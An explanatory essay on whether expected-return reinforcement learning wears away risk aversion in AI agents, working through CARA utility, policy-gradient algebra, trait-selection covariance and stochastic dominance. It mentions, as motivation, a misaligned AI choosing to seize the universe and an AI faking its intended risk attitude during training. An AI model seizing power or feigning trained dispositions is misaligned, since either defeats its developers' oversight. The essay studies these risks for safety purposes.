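# Why expected-return training pushes policies away from risk aversion, and when it does not

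## Risk premiums and policy gradients

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system, usually called an agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment and receives numerical rewards, and a training algorithm adjusts its behaviour to increase the total reward. The total depends partly on luck, so the standard algorithms aim to maximise its average. A risk-averse agent, by contrast, prefers a sure amount to a gamble with the same average, and will often accept a somewhat lower average in exchange for less spread. Researchers who want risk-averse AI systems therefore need to know whether an agent can stay risk-averse while it is trained to maximise average reward. Answering this requires a measure of risk aversion, which comes from economics, and the rule by which training changes behaviour, which comes from machine learning.

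### The price of a gamble

Economists describe an agent's attitude to gambles with a utility function u, which assigns a number to each level of wealth. The agent ranks gambles by expected utility, the probability-weighted average of u over the possible outcomes. If u is a straight line, the agent ranks gambles by their average payoff and is risk-neutral. If u flattens as wealth grows, each further dollar adds less utility than the one before. Losing $50 then lowers utility by more than winning $50 raises it, so the agent is risk-averse.

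The certainty equivalent of a gamble is the sure amount that the agent values as much as the gamble. The risk premium is the gamble's average payoff minus its certainty equivalent. HET Website's *The Theory of Risk Aversion* explains the premium as the most income an agent would give up to avoid the risk. The premium is zero for a risk-neutral agent.

In *Risk-Averse AIs* (Forethought, 2026), the philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill argue that developers should try to make AI systems risk-averse about money, computing power and similar goods. They give the example of an AI that chooses a certain $40 over a 50% chance of $100. The gamble averages $50, so a risk-neutral agent would take it.

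How averse must the agent be to prefer the $40? Thornley and MacAskill recommend constant absolute risk aversion, or CARA, which has the utility function

u(w) = 1 − exp(−αw),

where w is wealth in dollars and α is a positive number that sets the strength of the aversion. Their usual value is α = 0.01. To find the certainty equivalent C of a gamble X, set the utility of C equal to the expected utility of X and solve:

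C = −(1/α) ln E[exp(−αX)].

For the half chance of $100, the expectation inside the logarithm is ½e⁻¹ + ½, or about 0.684, and C is $37.99. The risk premium is $50 − $37.99 = $12.01. The agent takes the sure $40 because it is more than $37.99. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) work through the same gamble in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* and point out that the agent would gamble if the sure offer were $37 but would take a sure $39.

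The premium is the maximum the agent would give up in average payoff to avoid the risk, and the amount it actually gives up depends on the offer. By taking $40, the agent gives up $10 of average payoff, although it would have given up as much as $12.01. An agent with this kind of risk aversion will still reject a sure amount that is too small. In another example from Dhoot and colleagues, the same agent turns down a sure $5 for a 75% chance of $600. That gamble averages $450, and its certainty equivalent is about $138, far below the average but far above $5.

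CARA has two properties that matter for AI. First, adding a fixed sum to every outcome raises the certainty equivalent by that sum and leaves the risk premium unchanged, so an agent with a million dollars values a gamble the same as an agent with one dollar does. Independent background uncertainty doesn't change the valuation either, and Forethought notes that only CARA and risk-neutral agents have this property. A trainer can therefore judge whether a choice fits the target without knowing what the AI already owns or expects to earn. Second, CARA utility has an upper limit, because u never reaches 1 however large w becomes. At α = 0.01, a half chance of any prize, with nothing otherwise, is worth less than 100 × ln 2, or about $69.31.

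There is a quick way to estimate a premium without computing the full expectation. In an article of 1964, *Risk aversion in the small and in the large* (reprinted in 2013), the statistician John Pratt related the premium to a local measure of risk aversion. Suppose an agent with wealth w faces a risk ε that averages zero and has variance σ². Its premium π satisfies u(w − π) = E[u(w + ε)]. For a small risk, the left side is approximately u(w) − πu′(w), and the right side is approximately u(w) + ½σ²u″(w). Equating the two gives

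π ≈ ½ × A(w) × σ², with A(w) = −u″(w)/u′(w).

So the premium is about half of risk aversion times variance. For CARA utility, A(w) equals α at every level of wealth, which explains the "constant" in the name. The half chance of $100 has a variance of 2,500, and the formula gives ½ × 0.01 × 2,500 = $12.50, against the exact $12.01. The fit depends heavily on the stakes:

| Half chance of | Average | Certainty equivalent | Exact premium | Pratt's approximation |
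|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | $10 | $9.50 | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| $100 | $50 | $37.99 | $12.01 | $12.50 |
| $200 | $100 | $56.62 | $43.38 | $50.00 |
| $1,000 | $500 | $69.31 | $430.69 | $1,250.00 |

The approximation is useless in the last row, since no agent of this kind would pay $1,250 to escape a gamble that cannot lose money. The first row shows that when the stakes are small enough, a risk-averse agent behaves almost as if it were risk-neutral. A lower α extends this to larger stakes. Forethought also considers α = 0.000001, at which an agent is roughly indifferent between a sure $1,000 and a half chance of $2,001. That gamble averages $1,000.50, so the agent's risk premium is only about 50 cents, and Pratt's formula gives the same figure.

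### Training on the average

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each available action in each situation, or state, that an agent may face. In modern systems a neural network computes those probabilities. The network's parameters, written together as θ, are the numbers that training changes. One run through a task is an episode, and the return R is the total reward that the policy collects in it, often with later rewards counting for less. Both the policy and the environment can involve chance, so R varies from episode to episode. Standard reinforcement learning maximizes its mean:

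J(θ) = E[R].

*Measures of Variability for Risk-averse Policy Gradient* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2025) calls expected-return training the traditional, risk-neutral approach. The objective is risk-neutral because two policies with the same average return score equally, however widely their returns vary.

Policy-gradient methods increase J by repeatedly estimating the expected-return gradient, the direction of change in θ that raises J fastest, and taking a small step along it. The parameters affect the return only by making some episodes more probable and others less, and the algorithm usually has no formula for how the environment will respond. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a family of algorithms called REINFORCE that get around this. Luo and colleagues set out the derivation. Write P(τ; θ) for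 the probability of an episode τ. Since the derivative of log P is the derivative of P divided by P,

∇J(θ) = Σ R(τ) ∇P(τ; θ) = Σ P(τ; θ) R(τ) ∇log P(τ; θ),

where the sums run over all possible episodes. The second sum is an average over episodes that the policy itself generates. P(τ; θ) is a product of the environment's probabilities and the policy's, and the logarithm turns that product into a sum. The environment's terms do not depend on θ, so they vanish from the gradient. What remains is

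∇J(θ) = E[R × Σₜ ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ)],

where π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that the policy gives to action aₜ in state sₜ. An algorithm can estimate this by running the policy, recording what it did and what return followed, and averaging. Actions that preceded high returns become more probable relative to actions that preceded low ones.

Most implementations subtract a baseline, such as the policy's average return, from R, which makes the gradient estimates less noisy. The expected gradient stays the same because the policy's probabilities always add up to one, so ∇log π averages to zero.

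The formula becomes very simple when the whole task is one choice between a gamble and a sure amount. Let the reward be the number of dollars received, let p be the probability that the policy gambles, and let the only parameter be the log-odds of gambling, z = ln(p/(1 − p)). Write μ_G for the average payoff of the gamble and μ_S for the sure amount. Then J = pμ_G + (1 − p)μ_S. The derivative of p with respect to z is p(1 − p), which gives

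dJ/dz = p(1 − p)(μ_G − μ_S).

In the $40 example, the difference in means is $10. A policy that gambles half the time has a gradient of 0.25 × 10 = 2.5, and one that gambles a tenth of the time has a gradient of 0.9. Both are positive, so a step along the gradient makes gambling more likely. The gradient dJ/dz does not depend on the gamble's variance, so it would be the same if the gamble paid exactly $50 every time.

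Variance does affect individual updates. By the score formula in *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2025), the derivative of the log-probability with respect to z is 1 − p when the policy gambles and −p when it takes the sure amount. If p = ½ and the baseline is the policy's average return of $45, a winning gamble contributes (100 − 45) × ½ = 27.5 to the estimate, a losing gamble contributes (0 − 45) × ½ = −22.5, and taking the sure $40 contributes (40 − 45) × (−½) = 2.5. These outcomes have probabilities ¼, ¼ and ½, so the average contribution is 2.5, which matches the formula. A single losing gamble pushes the policy strongly towards caution, but over many episodes the wins outweigh the losses.

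The same pattern holds with more than two actions. A softmax policy turns one adjustable score per action, called a logit, into probabilities. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2026) includes a proof that the expected update to an action's logit is the action's probability times its advantage, which is how much its expected return exceeds the policy's average in that state. In the two-option task, the gamble's advantage is (1 − p)(μ_G − μ_S), and multiplying by p recovers the formula above. For tasks with many states, *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) gives an exact gradient that also includes a factor for how often the policy visits the state, and payoffs still enter only through expectations.

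### Return and resources

So far dollars and reward have been the same thing, but in general they differ, so "risk-averse AI" can mean two things. Risk aversion in return is aversion to spread in the score used for training. Risk aversion in resources is aversion to spread in money, computing power or other goods that the AI can use. Thornley and MacAskill make this distinction in a footnote to *Risk Averse AIs*, a post on the forum LessWrong that presents their proposal, and say they aim for risk aversion in resources.

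Risk-averse reinforcement learning is an established research field that mostly concerns return. Its methods replace J with an objective that also depends on spread. Nass, Belousov and Peters (2019), in *Entropic Risk Measure in Policy Search*, maximize the certainty equivalent of the return, using the same exponential formula as CARA with the return in place of dollars. As the risk-aversion coefficient shrinks to zero, their objective approaches the expected return. They tested the method on a simulated portfolio of 30 assets in which higher average returns came with higher risk. More risk-averse objectives produced returns with a narrower spread and a lower mean. Their motivation was robotics, where a policy that does well on average can still fail badly in a particular run. A similar worry applies to language models, whose harmful outputs may be rare but severe. Earlier methods for such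 models optimize conditional value-at-risk, the average over the worst part of the distribution of outcomes, and fix the degree of risk aversion during training. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, train a single policy whose degree of risk aversion users can set when they run the model.

Ordinary expected-return training can also make an agent risk-averse in resources. If a developer gives one point for taking the $40 and no points for gambling, training will strengthen the choice to take the $40. Always taking it earns the highest possible expected return in points but gives up $10 of average payoff in dollars. The two-option formula still applies, but μ_G and μ_S now stand for average points, and their difference has changed sign.

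The case for risk aversion in resources is that it could make a misaligned AI, one with goals its developers did not intend, willing to settle for a small payment. Forethought calculates that an AI with α = 0.01 would prefer a 51% chance of getting about $394 to a 50% chance of seizing the whole universe. A risk-neutral AI with the same chance of success would demand more than half the universe.

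People disagree about whether such a disposition would survive the rest of an AI's training. Forethought itself warns that training for capability "could incentivize risk attitudes that clash" with the intended ones. The pessimistic argument is that expected-return training gradually removes risk aversion, because the gradient points towards the riskier option wherever that option has the higher average return. But many tasks may never offer a choice between a higher average and a smaller spread, and developers could pay AIs according to reward in a way that removes the conflict. The return may also be so flat near its best value that training barely favors a bold policy over a cautious one, or regularization, an added term that penalizes some changes to the policy, may cancel the push. These replies are all consistent with the formula for dJ/dz, and concern the sign and size of the difference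 in means in the tasks developers use, what else affects the policy, and how far a change learned on one set of choices carries over to the rest.

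## The case that training on expected return wears risk aversion away

The pessimistic argument concerns a policy that is already risk-averse about its return and then undergoes ordinary expected-return training. It has four premises:

1. In some training tasks, another available policy has a higher expected return than the risk-averse one.
2. Starting from the risk-averse policy, some small change to the parameters raises the expected return.
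3. The training algorithm changes the parameters in the direction of the expected-return gradient.
4. Nothing else in the training process cancels that change.

The second premise doesn't follow from the first, because a better policy may exist even if every small change to the current one makes it worse. If the last three premises hold, training raises the policy's expected return. Showing that the policy also becomes less risk-averse requires proving that the higher average return comes with more risk. The same few lines of algebra prove this and show how much average return a risk-averse policy can forgo.

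### The cost of caution

Let m be a policy's expected return and ρ its risk premium, so that the certainty equivalent of its return is m − ρ. Call the risk-averse policy A and the mean-optimal policy N. A risk-averse agent chooses A because no available policy has a higher certainty equivalent, so

m(A) − ρ(A) ≥ m(N) − ρ(N).

Rearranging gives

m(N) − m(A) ≤ ρ(N) − ρ(A).

The mean gap is the average return that the risk-averse policy A forgoes relative to the risk-neutral policy N. It is at most N's risk premium minus A's. This bound holds for any utility function with a certainty equivalent, as long as the agent does not prefer N to A.

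In the running example, N takes the half chance of $100 and A takes the sure $40. At α = 0.01 the gamble has a risk premium of $12.01 and the sure amount has none, so the bound is $12.01. The actual gap in average return is $10, which is $2.01 less than the bound because the sure $40 exceeds the gamble's certainty equivalent of $37.99 by that amount. A risk-averse agent therefore does not always forgo its full risk premium in average return. The gap equals the gamble's premium only when the alternative is a sure amount that the agent finds exactly as good as the gamble, here $37.99.

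| Sure amount offered | Mean gap | Gradient dJ/dz if the policy gambles half the time |
|---|---|---|
| $37.99 | $12.01 | 3.00 |
| $40 | $10.00 | 2.50 |
| $45 | $5.00 | 1.25 |
| $49 | $1.00 | 0.25 |
| $50 | $0.00 | 0.00 |

The agent gambles when the sure offer is below $37.99 and takes the offer when it is above. Gambling has the higher expected return until the offer reaches $50, so the agent's choice lowers expected return only for offers between $37.99 and $50. The width of that range is the agent's risk premium. Training that covered the whole range and ran to completion would move the policy's switching point from $37.99 to $50, reducing its risk premium to zero.

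The risk premium can be large even when two options differ little in average payoff. The half chance of $1,000 has a premium of $430.69, but an agent that takes a sure $499 instead gives up only $1 of average payoff, and the training gradient depends on that $1.

When both options are risky, the safer one's premium matters too. Suppose the alternative to the half chance of $100 pays either $20 or $60 with equal probability. It has an average of $40, a premium of $1.99 and a certainty equivalent of $38.01, so the agent slightly prefers it. The bound is now $12.01 − $1.99 = $10.02, barely above the actual $10 gap between the averages.

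The missing step in the argument follows from the same inequality. Any policy B with a higher average return than A has a certainty equivalent no higher than A's, so B's premium, measured by the agent's original utility function, must exceed A's by at least as much as its average return does. If training moves the policy from the $40 to the gamble, its average return rises by $10 and its premium by $12.01, which leaves it $2.01 worse off by the original utility function.

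### The push at the margin

Many decisions are about how much risk to take, such as how much money to invest. In these decisions the policy's parameters can vary continuously, and calculus gives an exact relationship between the agent's attitude to risk and the training gradient.

The risk-averse agent maximizes J(θ) − ρ(θ), where J is the expected return and ρ is now the premium as a function of the parameters. Suppose both are differentiable and the maximum is interior, meaning that θ can move in every direction from it. The derivative of J − ρ is then zero, which gives

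∇J(θ) = ∇ρ(θ).

At its preferred point, the agent has accepted risk until a little more would add as much to the premium as to the expected return. The gradients of the two are therefore equal there. Expected-return training leaves out the premium, so it pushes the agent towards more risk unless the premium's gradient at that point is zero.

Consider an agent that invests a fraction x of a fixed budget in a risky asset and keeps the rest in a safe one. Its return is its profit beyond what the safe asset would have earned. Per unit invested, the risky asset has an average excess return of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.2. The agent's coefficient of risk aversion is 2.5 when the whole budget counts as one unit, which corresponds to α = 0.01 per dollar with a budget of $250. If the asset's returns follow a normal distribution, Pratt's formula is exact for CARA utility, so

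- the average return is 0.05x;
- the variance is 0.04x²;
- the premium is ½ × 2.5 × 0.04x² = 0.05x².

The certainty equivalent is 0.05x − 0.05x², which is highest at x = 0.5.

| Stake x | Average return | Premium | Certainty equivalent | Slope of average | Slope of premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.0125 | 0.0031 | 0.0094 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| 0.50 | 0.0250 | 0.0125 | 0.0125 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
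| 0.75 | 0.0375 | 0.0281 | 0.0094 | 0.05 | 0.075 |
| 1 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.1 |

The two slopes are equal at the agent's chosen stake of 0.5. If the stake is the parameter, each gradient step of size 1 raises it by 0.05, because the slope of the average return stays at 0.05 up to the maximum stake. After ten steps the policy invests everything. Its average return has doubled, but its certainty equivalent has fallen to zero, so an agent with the original attitude to risk would be indifferent between this policy and investing nothing.

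The mean gap here is 0.05 − 0.025 = 0.025. The premiums differ by 0.0375, which is the mean gap plus the 0.0125 fall in the certainty equivalent, as the bound requires.

The first steps make the agent only slightly worse off by its own standard. Raising the stake from 0.5 to 0.6 increases the average return by 0.005 and lowers the certainty equivalent by only 0.0005. The certainty equivalent reaches its maximum at 0.5, so it is flat there, while the average return is still rising. An agent that acted to protect its own preferences would therefore have only a weak reason to resist a small change.

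An agent with risk-aversion coefficient λ would choose x = 1.25/λ if that is below the limit on the stake. The fully trained policy invests everything, which fits any coefficient from 0 to 1.25. Its coefficient has therefore at least halved, but the limit makes it impossible to tell from this behaviour whether the policy is risk-neutral or moderately risk-averse.

In other tasks, the slope shrinks as the policy becomes less risk-averse. Suppose a trainer draws sure offers evenly between $0 and $100, always against a 50% chance of $100, and the policy's only parameter, t, is the lowest offer it accepts. The slope of the average return is then (50 − t)/100. At the risk-averse threshold of $37.99, the slope is about 0.12, because raising the threshold by a dollar changes one choice in a hundred and gains about $12 on that choice. The slope shrinks to zero as t approaches $50. Moving t from $37.99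 to $50 gains only about 72 cents per choice, on an average payoff of roughly $62.

The marginal identity doesn't apply to a policy at the boundary of the possible policies. In the choice between the $40 and the gamble, the risk-averse agent wants the probability of gambling, p, to be exactly zero. At p = 0, the average rises by $10 per unit of p and the premium by $12.03, so the agent would lower p further if it could go below zero. More gambling would still raise the average, but a policy that never gambles generates no experience from which to learn this. How quickly rare gambles become common depends on how strongly training pushes the policy toward gambling.

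### Risk aversion as a trait under selection

A neural network has no single parameter for risk aversion. Training changes many parameters at once and, as a by-product, makes a disposition towards caution more or less common. Evolutionary biology has an equation for this kind of change.

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive the equation for reinforcement learning. They define a trait by a score s, a number that measures how much of some property a model's response to a prompt has. The trait's level T is the average score over the model's responses. A training step changes the probability of each response, and the weight ω is the new probability divided by the old one. If no response that previously had zero probability becomes possible, ω averages to one under the old policy. The new average score is the old policy's average of ω × s, so

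ΔT = E[ωs] − E[s] = Cov(ω, s).

The covariance measures whether responses with high scores tend to rise in probability. In biology, this is the selection term of the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970 to describe changes in gene frequency. The full equation has a second term for traits whose score changes during the step, which can happen if the trait is a pattern in the network's internal activity. The second term is zero for a choice between gambles, because taking the $40 is equally cautious before and after the step.

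Caution fits Soubki and colleagues' definition of a trait, though they did not study risk attitudes. Let s be 1 when the policy takes the sure $40 and 0 when it gambles. If the policy starts out doing each half the time, a gradient step of size 0.01 raises the log-odds of gambling from 0 to 0.025 and the probability of gambling from 0.5 to 0.50625. The weights are 1.0125 for gambling and 0.9875 for caution. Their covariance with s is −0.00625, which is exactly the change in how often the policy is cautious.

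This relates caution to changes in probability. The next step is to relate it to return. In the two-option task, the covariance between gambling and return is

pμ_G − p[pμ_G + (1 − p)μ_S] = p(1 − p)(μ_G − μ_S),

where μ_G and μ_S are again the average payoffs of the gamble and the sure amount. This is the same expression as the policy gradient dJ/dz. So the gradient on the log-odds of gambling is the covariance between gambling and return, and the gradient on the log-odds of caution is the same number with a minus sign.

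The size of the change depends on the algorithm. *The Replicator-Optimization Mechanism* (2026) notes that some softmax policy gradients take the form of replicator dynamics, a standard model of evolution in which a type's share of the population grows in proportion to that share times its advantage over the average. Under that rule, a trait changes by the learning rate times the trait's covariance with return. An ordinary gradient step on the log-odds multiplies this change by p(1 − p), which slows it but keeps its direction.

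In a large network, the direction of a trait's change can differ as well. To a first approximation, the change is the learning rate times the dot product of the gradients of the trait's level and the expected return. Updates that improve performance elsewhere may also make the policy more cautious, even if caution itself lowers the return. The trait's covariance with return predicts the change well only when such side effects are small.

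Pooling different tasks can also give a misleading covariance. At α = 0.01, an agent prefers a sure $1,000 to a half chance of $2,010, but prefers a half chance of $10 to a sure $4. Suppose a policy makes each of these choices 90% of the time. Its cautious episodes have a much higher average payoff than its bold ones, because it is cautious mainly when the stakes are high. But caution lowers the average payoff by $5 in the first task and by $1 in the second, so training discourages it in both. Training changes how the policy responds to each task, not how often each task appears, so its effect on caution depends on the covariance within each task.

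Soubki and colleagues first tested their equation on a simple simulated policy with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions for each. An action's chance of reward depended only on its hidden quality. They gave some actions a trait that had no effect on reward, and varied its correlation with quality. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and rarer when it was negative, even though the reward rule never changed.

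They then trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each prompt contained a suggested answer, and the model earned reward only for answering correctly. The suggestion was right between 10% and 90% of the time, depending on the training run. When it was right at least half the time, the trained models followed almost every wrong suggestion in a separate test. When it was right 10% or 25% of the time, or absent, wrong suggestions had almost no effect by the end of training. The covariance estimate of the total change was within 0.033 of the measured value in every condition.

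The reward in this experiment had no term for deference to suggestions, but the models became deferential because deference was correlated with correct answers. In much the same way, a reward with no term for variance can make a policy bolder if bold choices are correlated with higher returns.

However, the equation explains a change after it has happened and does not predict the next one. Soubki and colleagues call it an accounting mechanism for this reason. In another experiment, they tracked 15 internal features of a model as it trained on arithmetic word problems. Their estimates for each step correlated at 0.98 with the measured changes. Features that initially correlated with reward generally grew but levelled off after about three to five steps, while the model's accuracy kept improving. A negative covariance between caution and return at the start of training therefore doesn't show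 how far caution will eventually fall.

A change in the policy's skill can change the covariance. The forum post *Physics of RL* describes a toy model in which an AI can solve a task either by reasoning about what earns reward or by using a skill specific to the task. Each approach improves with use, so one that starts out worse can become dominant if the AI learns it quickly enough. The post presents the model as a source of hypotheses and lists several unrealistic assumptions, including that getting better at one approach does not improve the other.

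Training on expected return can favor caution at first and then turn against it as the policy becomes more skilled. Suppose a bold strategy pays $100 when it works and nothing when it fails, while a cautious one pays $40. If the policy can make the bold strategy work only 30% of the time, the cautious strategy has the higher average return and training reinforces it. Once practice raises the success rate above 40%, training starts to favor the bold strategy. A developer who checked only early in training would find no conflict between caution and expected return.

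Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, also addresses why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for measuring the training pressures behind such changes, and tests it on different training pipelines and models. The framework is meant to help developers find and address the pressures that make misaligned traits more common. The researchers also want measurements to provide common ground for a debate that has so far relied mostly on qualitative arguments.

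To measure whether training rewards boldness, a developer could sample many responses to each training prompt, label each one as cautious or bold, and compare the two groups' average rewards. Suppose 60% of a policy's responses to a prompt are cautious, and these average a reward of 0.70, against 0.75 for the bold ones. The covariance between caution and reward is then 0.6 × 0.4 × (−0.05) = −0.012. Averaging the covariance over the training prompts would show the overall effect, and repeating the measurement during training would show whether that effect is growing or fading.

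Such measurements track behaviour, and several motivations can produce the same behaviour. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* proposes that training selects a cognitive pattern to the extent that the pattern leads to behaviour that causes its selection. The pattern's initial likelihood also matters. An AI that learns to take the half chance of $100 may have become indifferent to risk, or it may have learned that this kind of task rewards gambling while remaining averse to risk with its own money. Both patterns earn the same return, so the expected-return gradient alone does not favour either one.

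### Capability training and money

The argument so far concerns risk aversion in return, but it extends to risk aversion in resources when the training score rises in proportion to the resources an AI gains. For example, a developer might train an AI to run a simulated business and use the final bank balance as its score. An AI that turned down profitable gambles would score lower on average, and training would push it to accept them.

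In this way, capability training can produce the clash of risk attitudes that Forethought warns about. Thornley and MacAskill also accept that training may push AIs towards "ambition", their term for assigning high utility to large quantities of resources. The upper limit on CARA utility is meant to prevent such ambition.

The order of training makes the problem worse. Forethought suggests that developers may be able to instil risk aversion early, before an AI understands its situation well enough to fake the intended attitude. This would help guard against deception, but the risk aversion would then have to survive all the capability training that followed.

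Mixing the two kinds of training could help, depending on the proportions. Suppose the AI earns one point per $100 in a capability task, so taking a 50% chance of $100 earns 0.1 points more on average than taking a sure $40. In a risk-aversion task with the same options, the AI earns one point for taking the $40 and nothing for gambling. If a single tendency to gamble governs both tasks, one risk-aversion task offsets ten capability tasks. If the capability task instead gave one point per $10, one risk-aversion task would offset only one capability task. Developers usually choose the scale of rewards for other reasons, so they could change this balance without noticing.

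The calculation assumes that the AI treats the two tasks alike, but people often don't. Forethought notes that hedge fund traders are mostly risk-averse with their own wealth, and that their employers design their pay to make them trade closer to risk-neutrally with the fund's money. An AI could likewise learn to maximize the average profit of a simulated business while staying cautious about its own payments, and capability training would then leave its intended risk aversion intact. Whether AIs draw this distinction reliably is an empirical question. The pessimistic argument depends heavily on the answer, because developers will want AIs that are good at making money for other people.

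### The premises in dispute

Each of the earlier objections is to one of the argument's premises. Tasks without a conflict, and payments designed to remove it, undermine the first premise. For instance, if the sure amount in the running example were $60, training would reinforce the agent's choice. Tasks with only two returns, such as success and failure, need separate treatment.

A flat return undermines the second premise. In the example with varying offers, the slope shrinks to zero as the threshold approaches $50. A local optimum would also undermine the premise, because every small step away from it lowers the return and only a large jump would raise it.

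The fourth premise is that nothing opposes the gradient, but many training methods include something that does. When Soubki and colleagues trained their model on word problems, for example, they added a small penalty for departing from the initial policy. They also suggest subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a response shows an unwanted trait. In the running example, a $10 penalty for gambling would cancel the gradient, and a larger one would reverse it.

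The third premise, that the algorithm follows the average return, is only approximately true of some widely used methods. One of these is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Soubki and colleagues used in most of their experiments. GRPO samples a group of responses to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. A rare win of $5,000 raises the standard deviation along with the average, so the division shrinks the win's influence on the update. GRPO can therefore reinforce a gamble less than its expected return would suggest if the gamble's high average depends on rare, large wins.

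## Tasks in which caution and the best average coincide

Expected-return training can erode risk aversion only if some available policy has a higher average return than the one a risk-averse agent would choose. In many tasks no such policy exists. For example, a language model training on mathematics problems may earn one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one. A cautious agent and a bold one would both try to get as many right answers as possible. If most training looks like this, the pessimistic argument applies only to the rest.

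### Certain and two-valued returns

The simplest case is a task in which every action leads to a known return. A sure $60 has a certainty equivalent of $60 for every agent, so any agent that prefers more to less ranks sure amounts by size, as expected-return training does. Mathematics and programming tasks come close to this case. *RAPID* (2025), which introduces a training algorithm for small language models, assumes that an answer's reward is deterministic and calls this typical of such tasks.

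Even when grading is deterministic, a model may not know what score a method will earn. For example, a model might face a hundred problems that look alike to it. A risky method earns 100 points on half of them and nothing on the rest, while a cautious method earns 40 points on all of them. Because the model can't tell the problems apart, it has to use the same method on all of them, so on each problem it faces a choice between a half chance of 100 points and a sure 40. To remove the risk, the returns have to be certain given everything the policy can distinguish, which is a much stronger requirement than a consistent grader.

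Pass-or-fail grading gets around this difficulty. Let the return be either a low value L or a high value H, and let q be a policy's probability of getting H. Its expected utility is

E[u(R)] = u(L) + q × [u(H) − u(L)].

Expected utility rises with q because u(H) is greater than u(L), and expected return rises with q too. This holds for any increasing u, whatever its shape. Forethought similarly points out that if only two payments are possible, any AI will maximize its chance of the higher one, whatever its attitude to risk. Expected return and expected utility rank all policies in the same order, so any change to a policy that raises its expected return also raises its expected utility for every agent with an increasing u.

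This result also covers some algorithms that do not follow the expected-return gradient exactly. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, show that with binary rewards, several popular algorithms for language models, including REINFORCE and GRPO, perform gradient ascent on an increasing function of the probability of a correct answer to a given prompt. Every correct answer earns the same reward, so GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes only the relative weight of each prompt in training.

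### Stochastic dominance

Agents with different attitudes to risk can also agree when returns are uncertain and take many values. Economists call the general condition stochastic dominance, which compares whole distributions of outcomes.

A return X first-order dominates a return Y if, for every threshold, X is no more likely than Y to fall at or below it. *Beyond Expectations* (Cen, Mei and colleagues, 2024) explains that this is equivalent to being able to pair up the outcomes of X and Y so that X is never smaller than Y. If a software fix raises the score on some inputs and lowers it on none, the score with the fix dominates the score without it, and every agent that prefers more to less will prefer the fixed version.

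Second-order dominance is easier to satisfy. It compares how far returns fall short of a target η on average, counting the shortfall as zero when the return meets the target. X dominates Y to the second order if, for every η,

E[max(η − X, 0)] ≤ E[max(η − Y, 0)].

The table compares three options: a gamble that pays $40 or $70 with equal probability, the half chance of $100, and the sure $40.

| Target | Average shortfall of $40 or $70 | Average shortfall of half chance of $100 | Average shortfall of sure $40 |
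|---|---|---|---|
| $40 | $0 | $20 | $0 |
| $70 | $15 | $35 | $30 |
| $100 | $45 | $50 | $60 |

We only need to check targets equal to one of the payoffs, because the average shortfall changes in a straight line between them. The first gamble has the smallest shortfall, or ties for it, in every row, so it dominates both alternatives. It does not dominate the half chance of $100 to the first order, since it can never pay more than $70. Neither alternative dominates the other, because the sure $40 has a smaller shortfall at a target of $40 and a larger one at a target of $100. No payoff exceeds $100, so in the last row options with higher average payoffs have smaller shortfalls.

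Second-order dominance matters because every risk-averse agent respects it. Let b be the highest possible payoff, and let u be a smooth utility function that increases and never curves upwards. Integrating by parts gives

u(x) = u(b) − u′(b)(b − x) − ∫ |u″(η)| max(η − x, 0) dη,

where the integral runs from the lowest possible payoff to b. The expected utility of a gamble is therefore a constant minus a weighted sum of its average shortfalls. None of the weights is negative, so a gamble with smaller shortfalls at every target has at least as much expected utility. A risk-neutral agent agrees, because its utility function is a straight line and satisfies the same conditions.

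If the mean-optimal policy has second-order stochastic dominance over every other available policy, a risk-averse agent can choose it without giving anything up, and the mean gap is zero. This is the case when returns are deterministic or can take only two values. If two policies have normally distributed returns, the one with the higher average dominates whenever its variance is no larger. Dominance should also be common wherever training mainly teaches skill. For example, a programming agent that learns to run its tests before submitting will fail less often, which usually raises its average score and makes very bad scores rarer.

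But Cen and colleagues point out that a policy that dominates all the others may not exist, because in many pairs of gambles neither dominates the other. In the earlier investment example, a larger stake always brings a higher average and a wider spread, so no positive stake dominates a smaller one.

Even when the best policy dominates the others, training can change how a policy ranks the rest. Suppose a sure $60 is added to the choice between the sure $40 and the half chance of $100. The $60 dominates both, so it is the best choice for every risk-averse agent as well as under the training objective. If a softmax policy starts by choosing each option a third of the time, its average payoff is $50, and the advantages of the $60, the gamble and the $40 are 10, 0 and −10. A gradient step of size 0.01 raises the logit of the $60 by 0.033, lowers that of the $40 by the same amount and leaves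 the gamble's unchanged. The gamble is now more likely relative to the $40, so if the policy carries these logits over to a task without the $60, it will gamble more often than before. This cannot happen with two-valued returns, because every agent then ranks all the options the same way.

### The risk of elimination

In some tasks the average itself favours caution. Consider a gamble that pays +3 or −1 with equal probability, where a loss also eliminates the agent from the rest of the task. The gamble averages +1, so it looks attractive to a risk-neutral agent. If playing on is worth 5, however, the gamble returns

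½ × (3 + 5) + ½ × (−1) = 3.5

on average, against 5 for abstaining. An observer who saw only the immediate payoffs would think the agent risk-averse, yet any agent that maximized its expected total return would abstain too. In general, a gamble with immediate average m and probability d of elimination is worth taking only if m is greater than d times the value of playing on. Here the gamble becomes worthwhile when playing on is worth less than 2.

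*Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) studies this effect in a model called a survival bandit. The agent chooses repeatedly from a fixed set of gambles. Its budget rises and falls with its rewards, and play stops if the budget reaches zero. The agent aims to maximize its expected total reward over a fixed number of rounds, with no separate term for risk.

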